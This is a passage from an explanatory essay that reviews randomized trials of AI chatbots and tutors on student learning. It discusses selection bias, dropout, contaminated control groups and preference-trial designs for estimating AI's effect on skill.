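| 1 | 12 fraction problems | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| 2 | 11 fraction problems | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 5 reading questions | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests. A loss of 0.20 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

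In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users finished sooner, but they averaged 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for the other group.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland could add a GPT-4o study assistant to their course websites. The trial took place in ordinary courses and included 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p < 0.10). Students with the assistant also participated much less in online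 discussions, assignments and quizzes.

Using the assistant seems unlikely to have caused the whole 0.29 standard deviation drop in grades. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. If access affected only the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by an average of 0.29 ÷ 0.15 = 1.9 standard deviations. That would move an average student into the bottom 3% of the class, which seems far too large an effect for so little use.

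The courses may have differed in some other way. Grades depend on how strictly an instructor marks, and the trial had only 30 instructors. If half of them had the assistant, and instructors' average grades typically vary by 0.4 standard deviations, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the groups by about 0.15 standard deviations. Instructors also knew whether they had the assistant, so they may have taught or graded differently, for instance by answering fewer questions themselves. Course grades usually include homework too, so they don't measure only what students can do unaided. The trial is a reason to worry about how universities introduce AI, but it is weak evidence that using AI makes students worse.

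### Trials that found gains

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in a closely supervised trial at Middlebury College in Vermont. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Only students in some of the computer labs could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then answered five questions without aids. About a week later, they returned for a surprise test, in which they answered ten more questions and wrote another essay, again unaided.

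Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3% (a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, p = 0.021). A week later their lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.068), and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher (p = 0.083). Neither later result meets the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so the evidence that the gain lasted is only suggestive.

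The share of the gain that lasted was 54% when measured in percentage points and 75% in standard deviations. It was higher in standard deviations because scores on the ten-question test were less spread out. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes put the share at 76% even in percentage points, so the estimate isn't very stable. The gains are also small in absolute terms, at about a third of a question out of five at first and later four-tenths of a question out of ten.

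These figures measure the effect of being allowed to use AI. Only about 70% of the students with access used it, and Contractor and Reyes estimate the effect among those users at 10.4 percentage points. Their estimate assumes that access had no effect on the other 30%. This assumption is much more plausible in a 35-minute session than in the Maryland courses, where an instructor had a whole semester to adapt to the assistant.

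Students with access to AI scored higher but did not feel that they knew more. In the search experiments, by contrast, looking things up made people rate their own knowledge more highly.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Their random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average. The interval describes uncertainty about that average, so individual effects can lie well outside it. The results they collected include a loss of 0.19 for the Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot and a gain of 0.34 for students with a tutor built around their course text.

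The average counts against the claim that AI generally harms learning. But a school that simply allowed ChatGPT shouldn't expect a gain of 0.19, because many of the studies tested specially designed tutors. Some also compared AI with human tutoring or prewritten hints rather than with no help.

A newer and much larger trial supports the same conclusion. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and maths classes. Instructors designed the AI tools, and each class was randomly assigned to get its tool immediately or a term later. Students learned more in the classes that got their tools immediately.

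Like the Maryland trial, this one assigned whole classes, so the number of classes matters more than the number of students. The sample used to measure learning had 44 class-terms (one class in one term). An instructor who has just built something for her students may also teach with more enthusiasm that term. The trial therefore tests AI together with any extra enthusiasm from the instructor, much as some calculator studies tested calculators together with extra teacher training.

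### Why the results differ

These are the main results side by side:

| Trial | What the AI offered | When researchers measured learning | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Answers on request | Straight after practice | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | Hints only | Straight after practice | About 0 |
| Grace Liu and colleagues | Answers on request | Straight after practice | −0.20 to −0.45 |
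| Barcaui | Answers on request | After 45 days | −0.68 |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | Mostly direct answers | Final course grades | −0.29 to −0.37 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Answers on request | Straight after study, then after a week | +0.28, then +0.21 |

The most popular explanation is that AI harms learning when it supplies answers and helps when it supplies guidance. The Turkish trial supports this directly because it randomly assigned pupils to different kinds of chatbot. A trial in an econometrics course in Chile also supports it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, found that encouraging students to use an AI assistant did not raise their midterm scores, while guidance on how to use it raised their final exam scores.

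Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which learners had the same AI tool and researchers steered a randomly chosen group towards using it as a tutor. The steering raised later test scores in four experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. It didn't raise scores in the other two, although in one of them written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the tool.

Some results contradict the explanation. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Students who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. The Middlebury students could have ChatGPT write their whole essay, and they still learned more on average. In both the Middlebury trial and Grace Liu's, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than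 people who had the AI do the work, but they chose how to use the AI rather than being assigned to one use or the other.

Study time may matter as much as the answers AI gives. Barcaui's ChatGPT users finished sooner, so they probably spent less time with the material. At Middlebury, both groups studied for about 33 minutes, and students couldn't leave early if they finished early. Those with AI spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. When study time is fixed, students can put the time AI saves back into learning, but at home they might spend it on something else. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude from their results that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

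The trials also involved different kinds of learning. People get better at fractions by working through them, so a chatbot that does the working removes the practice. Answering questions about gene editing mainly requires having read and understood something about it, and a chatbot can explain it. This difference might explain the contrast between the maths trials and the Middlebury trial. It explains the reading experiment less well, because adults are unlikely to become noticeably better readers by answering five questions. Reduced effort seems a more likely cause in that experiment, where people who had used AI skipped more of the questions.

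The learners also differed. Middlebury students averaged 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and most students at the college already used AI. Strong students may more easily tell when an explanation makes sense. In the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and SAT scores. Similarly, calculators held back only the third graders who knew few multiplication facts.

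Incentives alone don't explain the pattern. Grace Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers, so people who had lost their assistant had little reason to keep trying. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for thirty $100 prizes, worth somewhat less than a dollar per answer, which might have been enough to keep people trying. But the Maryland students did worse even with their grades at stake.

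The researchers' own expectations are probably not the main cause either. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the Maryland trial with another by the same researcher, in which a little maths practice with AI may have helped struggling middle schoolers.

### How long the effects last

Trials have found both harm and gains within minutes, and both have outlasted the session. The delay before the test therefore can't explain the opposite results, but it can help rule out temporary causes. For example, annoyance at losing an assistant can't explain Barcaui's result, because it would have passed after 45 days.

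A lasting gap doesn't necessarily mean lasting damage to the mind, because a student who never understood a topic still won't understand it two months later unless she studies it again. Barcaui tested students on the topic they had prepared. To find out whether ChatGPT had made them worse at learning, he would have needed to give both groups a new topic to study without it.

Evidence that gains last is just as limited. Walker and colleagues cite a trial with 58 American high school students in which an interactive AI textbook still raised scores three to seven days later. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on maths practice, found at best marginal gains on a delayed test. These gains appeared when students had AI tutoring and had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, and they were mostly in material the students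 had practised. Walker and colleagues conclude that the research does not yet show whether AI can produce long-term learning gains.

### Who is left at the end

Selection can return after random assignment if different kinds of people leave each group, or if researchers remove them.

In Experiment 1, Grace Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Because the AI group could copy the chatbot's answers, these rules excluded only 6 of its 191 members (3%), compared with 43 of 163 in the control group (26%).

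A rough calculation suggests that removing these participants could account for most of the 17-point gap between the groups. If they would have solved 10% of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's average from 74% to 57% and the AI group's from 57% to 56%, leaving a gap of less than 2 points. If they would have solved 30%, the gap would be about 6 points.

The gap was also 6 points in Experiment 2, in which the researchers used a short pretest to decide whom to exclude. Everyone took the pretest before anyone had access to AI, so the chatbot could not help people pass. This time the researchers removed 41 people from each group. When they kept only people who had solved all three pretest problems, the gap was 7 points (78% against 85%).

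Experiment 2's estimate of −0.20 is therefore much more trustworthy than Experiment 1's −0.45. Exclusions may not explain the whole difference, since the confidence intervals overlap (−0.69 to −0.22 in Experiment 1 and −0.36 to −0.03 in Experiment 2). In Experiment 3, the researchers again excluded people based on a pretest, though it had only one question. They removed 18% of the AI group and 14% of the control group. Also dropping the two lowest scorers from the AI group, to make the groups equal in size, left a gap of 11 points.

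Participants can also drop out, particularly when a trial has a second session. Only 85 of Barcaui's 120 students took the test after 45 days. If the most diligent ChatGPT users or the least diligent members of the other group were more likely to miss it, the measured gap between the groups would be too large. If the opposite happened, the gap would be too small. At Middlebury, 205 of the 211 students came back. Contractor and Reyes had promised them $50 for attending both sessions and $5 for attending only the first, which probably helped.

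Dropout is a bigger problem in one of the most widely reported studies of AI and thinking. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp, to study 54 people writing essays. Over three sessions, some wrote with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. That doesn't show harm, because people who have help with an essay can be expected to do less of the mental work.

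The evidence for a lingering effect comes from a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it. Only 18 of the 54 participants returned, and they may not be typical. The suggestion that ChatGPT leaves people with a "cognitive debt" thus rests on about nine people who had used it before. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stankovic, Hirche and colleagues also criticise the paper's small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results.

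### Control groups that use AI anyway

A trial compares people with AI to people without it only if the control group doesn't use AI. Grace Liu and colleagues asked their control group not to use it, but the participants were at home on their own computers. The researchers required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use, and hardly anyone entered a decimal. But this requirement wouldn't stop anyone from using a chatbot, which can produce fractions.

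The direction of the error depends on when people cheat. If members of the control group use AI while practising, they become more like the AI group, and the trial understates the effect. Suppose practising with AI lowers later scores by 6 points, and 30% of the control group secretly use it as the AI group does. The control group's average then drops by 1.8 points, so the researchers measure a gap of 4.2 points instead of 6.

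If people in the control group use AI during the final test, their scores go up and AI seems more harmful than it is. For this to explain the whole 6-point gap in Experiment 2, about 21% of the control group would have had to copy perfect answers while nobody in the AI group did. That seems unlikely, because people in the AI group had just lost their assistant and had at least as much reason to open another one. A smaller difference in cheating could still account for part of the gap.

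At Middlebury, two supervisors watched each lab. Detection software still flagged 6.6% of the control group's essay text as AI-generated, though some of this may be false alarms. Rule-breaking on the first test was a more serious problem. The share of students who admitted to it was 9.6 percentage points higher among those who had been using AI than in the control group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that violations account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Leaving out everyone who admitted to one cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations, but this removes more people from one group than from the other, which could bias the result. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so it gives a cleaner comparison, although its result is less certain.

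Researchers can hardly supervise the control group in a trial that lasts a semester. The Maryland students without the study assistant could still use ChatGPT, so the trial measures the effect of adding one more chatbot for students who already have access to others. As AI use spreads, control groups that don't use it will become harder to find.

### Practice and the missing group

Even a perfectly run trial that randomly assigns access to AI can't show whether AI reduced people's skill. The control group practises during the session, while people who get answers from a chatbot practise less. The control group may then do better because it improved, even if the chatbot users lost no skill.

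Grace Liu's second experiment illustrates this. From the pretest to the final test, the control group's average rose by about 1 point and the AI group's fell by about 4. But the pretest problems were easier, so the drop doesn't mean anyone got worse at fractions. The control group may have kept its score up because it had practiced on eleven more problems. One of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem. Control participants had worked it out for themselves a few minutes earlier, or had seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many people in the AI group had just asked for the answer.

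To separate the possibilities, researchers need another group that neither practises nor uses AI, perhaps watching an unrelated video instead. Suppose people who practise alone score 77% and people who practise with AI score 71%. If people who do neither score 65%, practising with AI taught people something, but less than practising alone did. If they score 71%, practising with AI taught people nothing. If they score 75%, practising with AI left people worse off than doing nothing, at least temporarily.

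Kovanović and Marrone (2025), in *MIT researchers say using ChatGPT can rot your brain*, make a similar objection to the EEG study. By the fourth session, the unaided group had already written three essays, while the ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. Familiarity with the task could explain the difference without any cognitive debt.

Some trials include people who get no help. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and reports equivalent gains from both kinds of tutor. But comparing tutored people with untutored people can show only whether tutoring is better than none. To find out whether AI users learn less than they would by working alone, researchers also need a group that does the same exercises unaided.

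Less effort could also lower the AI group's scores, and comparing them with those of a group that does nothing would not reveal this. Grace Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong. Of the problems people attempted, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 83% in Experiment 1, 79% and 83% in Experiment 2, and 83% and 90% in Experiment 3. More skipping by the AI group therefore seems to explain about a third to a half of each gap in overall scores. This estimate is rough because people mostly skip problems they expect to get wrong, and they can also try less hard without skipping.

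None of these trials can separate the effect of relying on AI from the effect of lost practice. To show that AI causes skill loss, researchers would need to follow already skilled people for months or years, along with a group that stops using the skill without handing it to AI. For example, a programmer who spends two years as a manager probably gets rusty at programming. If programmers who hand their coding to AI for two years get rusty at the same rate, the cause is lack of practice, and regular practice without AI should prevent it. If they decline faster, relying on AI does some harm beyond the lost practice.

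## Comparing heavy and light users inside a trial

In the larger of their two fraction experiments, Grace Liu and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among people who had asked the AI for answers. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the others to begin with. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether people could avoid the harm by using AI differently.

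*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the kind of help a system is set up to give, such as answers, hints or feedback (the assigned condition), from how much of the planning, producing and checking a person actually does (the realised allocation of mental work). For example, one student may click through a tutor's hints without thinking, while another asks a chatbot for the answer and then works out why it is right.

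Three of the studies that Fan reviews randomly assigned the kind of help, as the Turkish trial did. Others, including the fraction experiments and the Middlebury trial, randomly assigned only access. No study randomly assigned the mental work. Fan therefore considers the idea that results depend on who does the thinking a strong candidate, but not established.

### People who ignored the assistant

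At the end of the experiment, Liu and colleagues asked everyone in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The pretest scores below are the final scores minus the reported changes, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Group | People | Pretest | Final test | Change (points) | Skipped on final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | −11 | 13% |
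| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | +5 | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 78% | 89% | +11 | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | +1 | 7% |

The non-users and the control group both worked through the problems without AI, yet the non-users solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 21). AI use can't explain the difference, since 31 of the 37 non-users never sent the assistant a message. More likely, people who turn down help are better at fractions or more willing to work at them.

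The control group presumably contains about 33 people of the same kind, but researchers can't identify them because they never had the chance to turn down an assistant.

The 271 people who used the AI averaged 68%, 21 points below the non-users. Someone who saw only the AI group might attribute the whole gap to the assistant.

### The effect among users

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how much of that gap the AI caused. About 88% of the AI group used the assistant, so about 88% of the control group would probably have used it too. The two averages are then:

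AI group = 0.88 × users + 0.12 × non-users

control group = 0.88 × would-be users + 0.12 × would-be non-users

Now assume that access changes nothing for people who don't use it. Non-users and would-be non-users then have the same average, and those terms cancel when we subtract one line from the other:

effect among users = effect of access ÷ share who used it = (71 − 77) ÷ 0.88 ≈ −7 points

This implies that the would-be users in the control group averaged about 75%. The 21-point gap then consists of about 7 points of harm and 14 points of selection.

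These figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect among users runs from about −13 to −1 points, so the harm could be substantial or trivial. The 14-point estimate for selection also depends on the scores of only 37 non-users.

The assumption about non-users could fail too. A non-user might try harder to prove that she doesn't need the assistant, or might find it distracting. *GEEPERs* (2022), which analyses an experiment that offered students video help with maths, notes that an offer could affect even students who never take it up, though probably only slightly. In the fraction experiment, even a 5-point effect on non-users would change the estimate for users by less than 1 point, because so few people ignored the assistant.

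A difference in the instructions is more worrying. Liu and colleagues encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Some of the 7 points may therefore come from the AI group not getting the control group's advice, rather than from the assistant.

Contractor and Reyes made the same kind of estimate at Middlebury. In the July version of their paper, access raised scores on the first test by 6.7 percentage points and AI use by 67.3 points, which gives an effect of 6.7 ÷ 0.673 = 10.0 points among users. The standard error also grew, from 3.2 to 4.8 points, so the larger estimate is no more certain. The assumption matters more here because about a third of the students with access didn't use AI. If access alone had changed those students' scores by 5 points, the estimate for users would be off by about 2.4 points.

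The result also depends on who counts as a user. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) describes a trial that assigned each of 759 business students to talk to an AI tool before two of their case discussions. In each session, at least 92% of the assigned students whose sessions were observed had a conversation with the tool, but only 38% to 67% talked for ten minutes or more, the study's threshold for use.

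Suppose assigning students to the tool raised their scores by an average of 2 points. If 95% of them count as users, the effect among users is about 2.1 points. If 50% do, it is 4 points. The 4-point estimate is right only if the tool had no effect on students who used it too little to count as users, such as those who had a nine-minute conversation.

### Answers or hints?

The average effect among users doesn't show whether asking for answers did more harm than asking for hints. To find that out, we would need to know what each kind of user would have scored without AI, and the control group reveals only the average. At least three explanations fit the results, if non-users would have scored 89% either way:

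| What is going on | Answer-seekers without AI | Hint-seekers without AI | Effect on answer-seekers | Effect on hint-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers do harm | 75% | 76% | −10 | 0 |
| Answers and hints do equal harm | 72% | 83% | −7 | −7 |
| Answers do harm, hints help | 77% | 71% | −12 | +5 |

The hint-seekers scored about 5 points lower than the answer-seekers on the pretest. This is some evidence against the idea that AI harmed both groups equally, which would require the hint-seekers to be much better at fractions. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in pretest scores or skipping, and concluded that people had started with similar skill and motivation.

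But the pretest was too easy to establish that. It had three one-step problems, such as 3/5 + 1/4, while two of the three final problems were multi-step, such as (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4). About half of the participants solved the whole pretest, so it couldn't distinguish people who were competent at fractions from people who were excellent. It was also a poor measure of persistence, since an easy problem gives people little reason to give up.

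The pretest missed much of the difference between the non-users and the control group. The non-users started about 2 points ahead and finished 12 points ahead, although both groups had practised the same problems without AI. If we judged the effect of AI by how much each group improved, ignoring the assistant would seem to raise scores by 10 points, and asking it for answers would seem to lower them by 12. If differences between people can produce the apparent 10-point gain, they may also account for much of the apparent 12-point loss.

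Participants also described their AI use only after the final test, so someone who had just struggled may have been more willing to admit asking for answers. Liu and colleagues say that this part of their analysis is "not necessarily causal", but then write that it shows how reliance "negatively impacts persistence and independent performance". The trial supports a causal claim about access to AI, but not about asking it for answers rather than hints.

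### Explaining or drafting

Contractor and Reyes had a language model group the AI users by their chat logs, rather than relying on the students' own descriptions. Of these users, 49% had worked with the AI, mostly by having it explain concepts, and 32% had used it to do the work for them, such as drafting the essay. Another 8% had done both, and the rest had only chatted off-topic.

| Type of use | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Unaided essay a week later |
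|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI worked with the student | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| AI did the work | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.54 | +0.02 |

The figures show how far each group was ahead of the control group, in standard deviations. Students who did both are counted in both rows. Students who had the AI draft their essays turned in much better work at first, but that lead disappeared when they had to write alone. This makes sense, since the AI had written part of the first essay.

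The evidence that they learned less is much weaker. On the test a week later, the two kinds of users were 0.10 standard deviations apart. Chance could easily explain that difference, since the standard errors of their leads were 0.15 and 0.19.

The comparison also has the same weakness as the one in the fraction experiment. Contractor and Reyes compared each kind of user with the entire control group, but students who let AI draft their essay should be compared with control students who would have done the same. The students who let AI draft their essay spent about 8% less time on the learning task than those who worked with the AI. The AI may have saved them time, or they may have cared less about the task to begin with.

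*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports on a trial with 318 university students. University ranking and prior knowledge were linked to exam scores, but much less so after accounting for how students had used AI. The study suggests that a good background improves results partly by leading students to use AI proactively and critically. But if well-prepared students are the ones who use AI critically, some of the apparent benefit of critical use may come from being well prepared.

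Principal stratification is a more careful way to study types of users. Researchers estimate how people in the control group would have used the tool, then compare people of the same type across the two groups. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) uses this method to examine whether students who tend to ask for many hints benefit more from teaching software than students who ask for few. Because the method relies on random assignment, researchers don't need to have measured every confounder.

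However, nobody observes how control students would have used the software, so researchers need a model or earlier data to predict it. Three easy fraction problems would predict it badly. The method would also show only how access affects people inclined to ask for answers, not what would happen if they asked for hints instead.

### Matching people on their first scores

Researchers more often try to find non-users who resemble the users. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, did this with 132 adults who solved logic puzzles by using clues to work out the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again.

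Participants with access to the "AI" could ask it for help once per puzzle, which took 0.2 points off their score if they solved it. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave correct information. It showed 47 people the position of one object and 43 people the positions of three. The other 42 had no access.

Wu and colleagues classed 24 people as heavy users because they asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, and 36 as light users. They then used propensity-score matching, which works like this for heavy users:

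1. Estimate each person's probability of being a heavy user from their accuracy and speed in the first phase. This probability is the propensity score.
2. Pair each heavy user with the non-user whose propensity score is closest.
3. Compare the two sides of these pairs in the last phase.

In the last phase, heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their partners placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Light users were about as fast as their partners and slightly more accurate (4.95 against 4.61, p = 0.08).

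Matching makes this more informative than simply comparing users with non-users, because the pairs started with similar accuracy and speed. But they may still differ in other ways. A patient person and an impatient one can get the same score in eight minutes, yet the impatient one will probably ask for more help and would probably learn less even without help. People also learn at different speeds, which a single early score can't show.

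The choice of partners may add to the problem. Of the 72 people who never asked for help, only 42 were in the group without access. The other 30 had access but didn't use it, like the unusually successful non-users in the fraction experiment. If many of those 30 served as partners, the heavy users were compared with people who may have been especially able or determined.

Even perfect matching on first scores leaves some difference in ability, because a short test is partly luck. Suppose would-be heavy users normally place 4.0 objects correctly and non-users 4.8, and 60% of the variation in first scores within each group reflects lasting differences. Take a heavy user and a non-user who both scored 4.4. The heavy user was probably lucky and the non-user unlucky, so next time we should expect:

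heavy user: 4.0 + 0.6 × (4.4 − 4.0) = 4.24

non-user: 4.8 + 0.6 × (4.4 − 4.8) = 4.56

They would end up 0.32 objects apart even if AI had no effect. That is more than a third of the gap Wu and colleagues found, although the numbers in the example are invented.

Their randomised comparison gives a less dramatic result. In the last phase, people who had been offered three positions did about as well on average as people without access. People who had been offered one position solved fewer objects per minute than people without access, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that revealing a single object interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

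Splitting the groups by first-phase scores is also safe, because everyone earned those scores before anyone had help. Among people with low first scores, those offered three positions went on to place 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for those without access. Among people with high first scores, the figures were 5.19 and 4.82. The more informative help may therefore have held back weaker participants and helped stronger ones, but each of these groups had only about 20 people. The weaker participants also asked for help more often, on 37% of puzzles compared with 22%, so selection occurred in this trial too.

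### The follow-up

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran a similar experiment with 124 people. This time each request revealed one object, and people could make several requests per puzzle. The researchers randomly varied the penalty, so one group lost 0.1 points per request and another lost 0.18. A third group had no access.

People who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who didn't (3.42 correct objects per minute against 3.86). But in a statistical model that adjusted for initial ability, the number of requests was not linked to how much people improved, while spending a larger share of the time working alone before asking for help was linked to more improvement. A person who worked alone for one minute more than average, out of 20, had a predicted final accuracy about 1.5% higher.

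This suggests that thinking first matters more than how often people ask. But participants chose how long to think before asking, and Wu and colleagues call the link associational. The link is also fragile, because its 95% interval included zero when they added the price groups to the model.

Selection can't explain differences between the price groups, because prices were assigned at random. People made 6.7 requests on average at the low price and 3.3 at the high price. Between the first and last phases, the group without access improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, the high-price group by 1.66 and the low-price group by 1.32. If price affected learning only through the number of requests, each request reduced the improvement by about 0.09 objects per minute in both groups. But with only about 40 people per group, chance could easily produce differences this large.

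## Experiments that vary the choice to rely

Wu and colleagues charged some people more for help, which changed how often those people asked for it, but everyone with access could still decide whether to ask. Researchers can also let some people choose whether to use a tool and take that choice away from others. Comparing the two groups can show both who chooses the tool and how it affects them.

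### Chosen and required methods

In the 1990s, psychologists varied whether people could choose to use a calculator. Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and younger adults' strategy choices in multiplication*, studied how 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds multiply in their heads, with a calculator, or with pencil and paper. In their choice/no-choice method, each person solves some problems by a method they choose and others by one the researchers assign.

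The required rounds are necessary because people don't pick methods at random. Suppose people get 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones right in their heads. With a calculator they get 97% and 80%, because they sometimes mistype long numbers. When everyone has to use one method on an equal mix of problems, accuracy is 74% with mental arithmetic and 88.5% with the calculator. But if everyone does the easy problems mentally and saves the calculator for the hard ones, the choice rounds show 98% accuracy for mental arithmetic and 80% for the calculator, so the calculator seems to make people worse.

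Researchers can also use the required rounds to check whether people choose well, because those rounds show which method works best for each person. The experiment that found people using too many reminders took this approach.

However, this design measures how well people do with a tool, not how well they do after it is taken away. Since everyone uses every method, a general skill test at the end can't show which method changed their skill. To find that out, researchers need different people to practise in different ways.

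### Letting only some people choose

In a two-stage preference trial, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. People in one group choose their treatment, and researchers randomly assign treatments to people in the other. *Optimal allocation of participants for the estimation of selection, preference and treatment effects* (2012) points out that a conventional trial cannot estimate how much people's choices matter, because no participants choose their treatment.

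In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to three groups that practise reasoning problems for a year. One group must use AI, one must work without it, and one may choose. Everyone then takes a test without AI.

| Group | Average score without AI |
|---|---|
| Must use AI | 59.8 |
| Must work without AI | 64.0 |
| May choose: the 60% who choose AI | 57.0 |
| May choose: the 40% who decline it | 70.0 |
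| May choose: everyone | 62.2 |

Inside the choice group, AI users score 13 points lower than non-users, as in the survey example at the start. The other two groups make it possible to split that gap:

effect on people who choose AI = (choice group − no-AI group) ÷ share who choose AI = (62.2 − 64.0) ÷ 0.6 = −3

effect on people who decline AI = (AI group − choice group) ÷ share who decline it = (59.8 − 62.2) ÷ 0.4 = −6

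The first formula is the same division we used to find the effect among users in the fraction experiment. The people who chose AI scored 57 with it, so they would have scored 60 without it. Selection accounts for 60 − 70 = −10 points of the gap, and AI accounts for 57 − 60 = −3 points.

A trial that randomly assigns access already includes two of these groups, because people with access can choose whether to use AI and the control group can't use it. Adding a group that must use AI shows what would happen to people who don't want it if an employer required it. In this example, they would lose twice as much as people who choose to use it.

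Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, set out the general version, which the statistician Rücker proposed. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + treatment + selection + preference + chance

The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups without a choice, here 59.8 − 64.0 = −4.2. The selection effect compares people who would choose AI with people who would decline it, averaged over working with and without it:

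selection effect = [(57 + 60) − (64 + 70)] ÷ 2 = −8.5

The 64 is what people who would decline AI score when they have to use it. The result differs from −10 because it averages the 10-point gap between the two kinds of people without AI and the 7-point gap with it. The preference effect is half the difference between what AI does to each kind of person:

preference effect = [(57 − 60) − (64 − 70)] ÷ 2 = 1.5

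All this assumes that having a choice doesn't itself change anyone's score. If people work harder with a tool they picked than with the same tool when a researcher assigns it, the formulas give the wrong answer. The preference effect could also arise either because people who dislike AI learn less from it or because they resent having to use it and stop trying.

Many people may have no preference. In one medical trial that Walter and colleagues analyse, 69% of those offered a choice had no preferred treatment. Rücker assumed that such people either don't exist or respond like the average participant, and Walter and colleagues show that this assumption can bias the results. They recommend letting people say that they have no preference, randomly assigning a treatment to those who say so, and analysing them separately.

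The design also needs enough people who choose AI and enough who decline it. Suppose half of the 1,000 people may choose, the rest are assigned evenly to AI or no AI, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. By the simplest of Walter and colleagues' formulas, the selection effect has a standard error of about 2 points if 60% choose AI. If 95% choose it, the standard error is about 12 points, because only 25 people in the choice group decline. The estimated effect of AI on people who choose it would still be fairly precise, with a standard error just over 1 point.

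### Chess players with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani varied how much choice learners had, but their experiment didn't include all three groups. (The Bastanis also worked on the Turkish trial.) More than 200 chess-club students trained on a custom app for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching. Everyone had the same app, except that one randomly chosen group also had a button for requesting help. By the end, that group's performance had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the other group.

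The groups in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* differed in the kind of help they could get as well as in who controlled it, although the title suggests only the difference in control. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both groups got the same automatic alerts, which told them that a position contained an excellent move without revealing it. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the move or showed and explained it. The button, by contrast, revealed the best move before the student had tried to find it.

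Students with the button could get more help, and that help revealed more. The trial supports a causal claim about adding such a button, but it can't show that choosing when to get help is harmful in itself. To test that, researchers could pair each student who has the button with one who doesn't, and show the second student a move whenever the first asks for one. Both would see the same number of moves, but only the first would control when.

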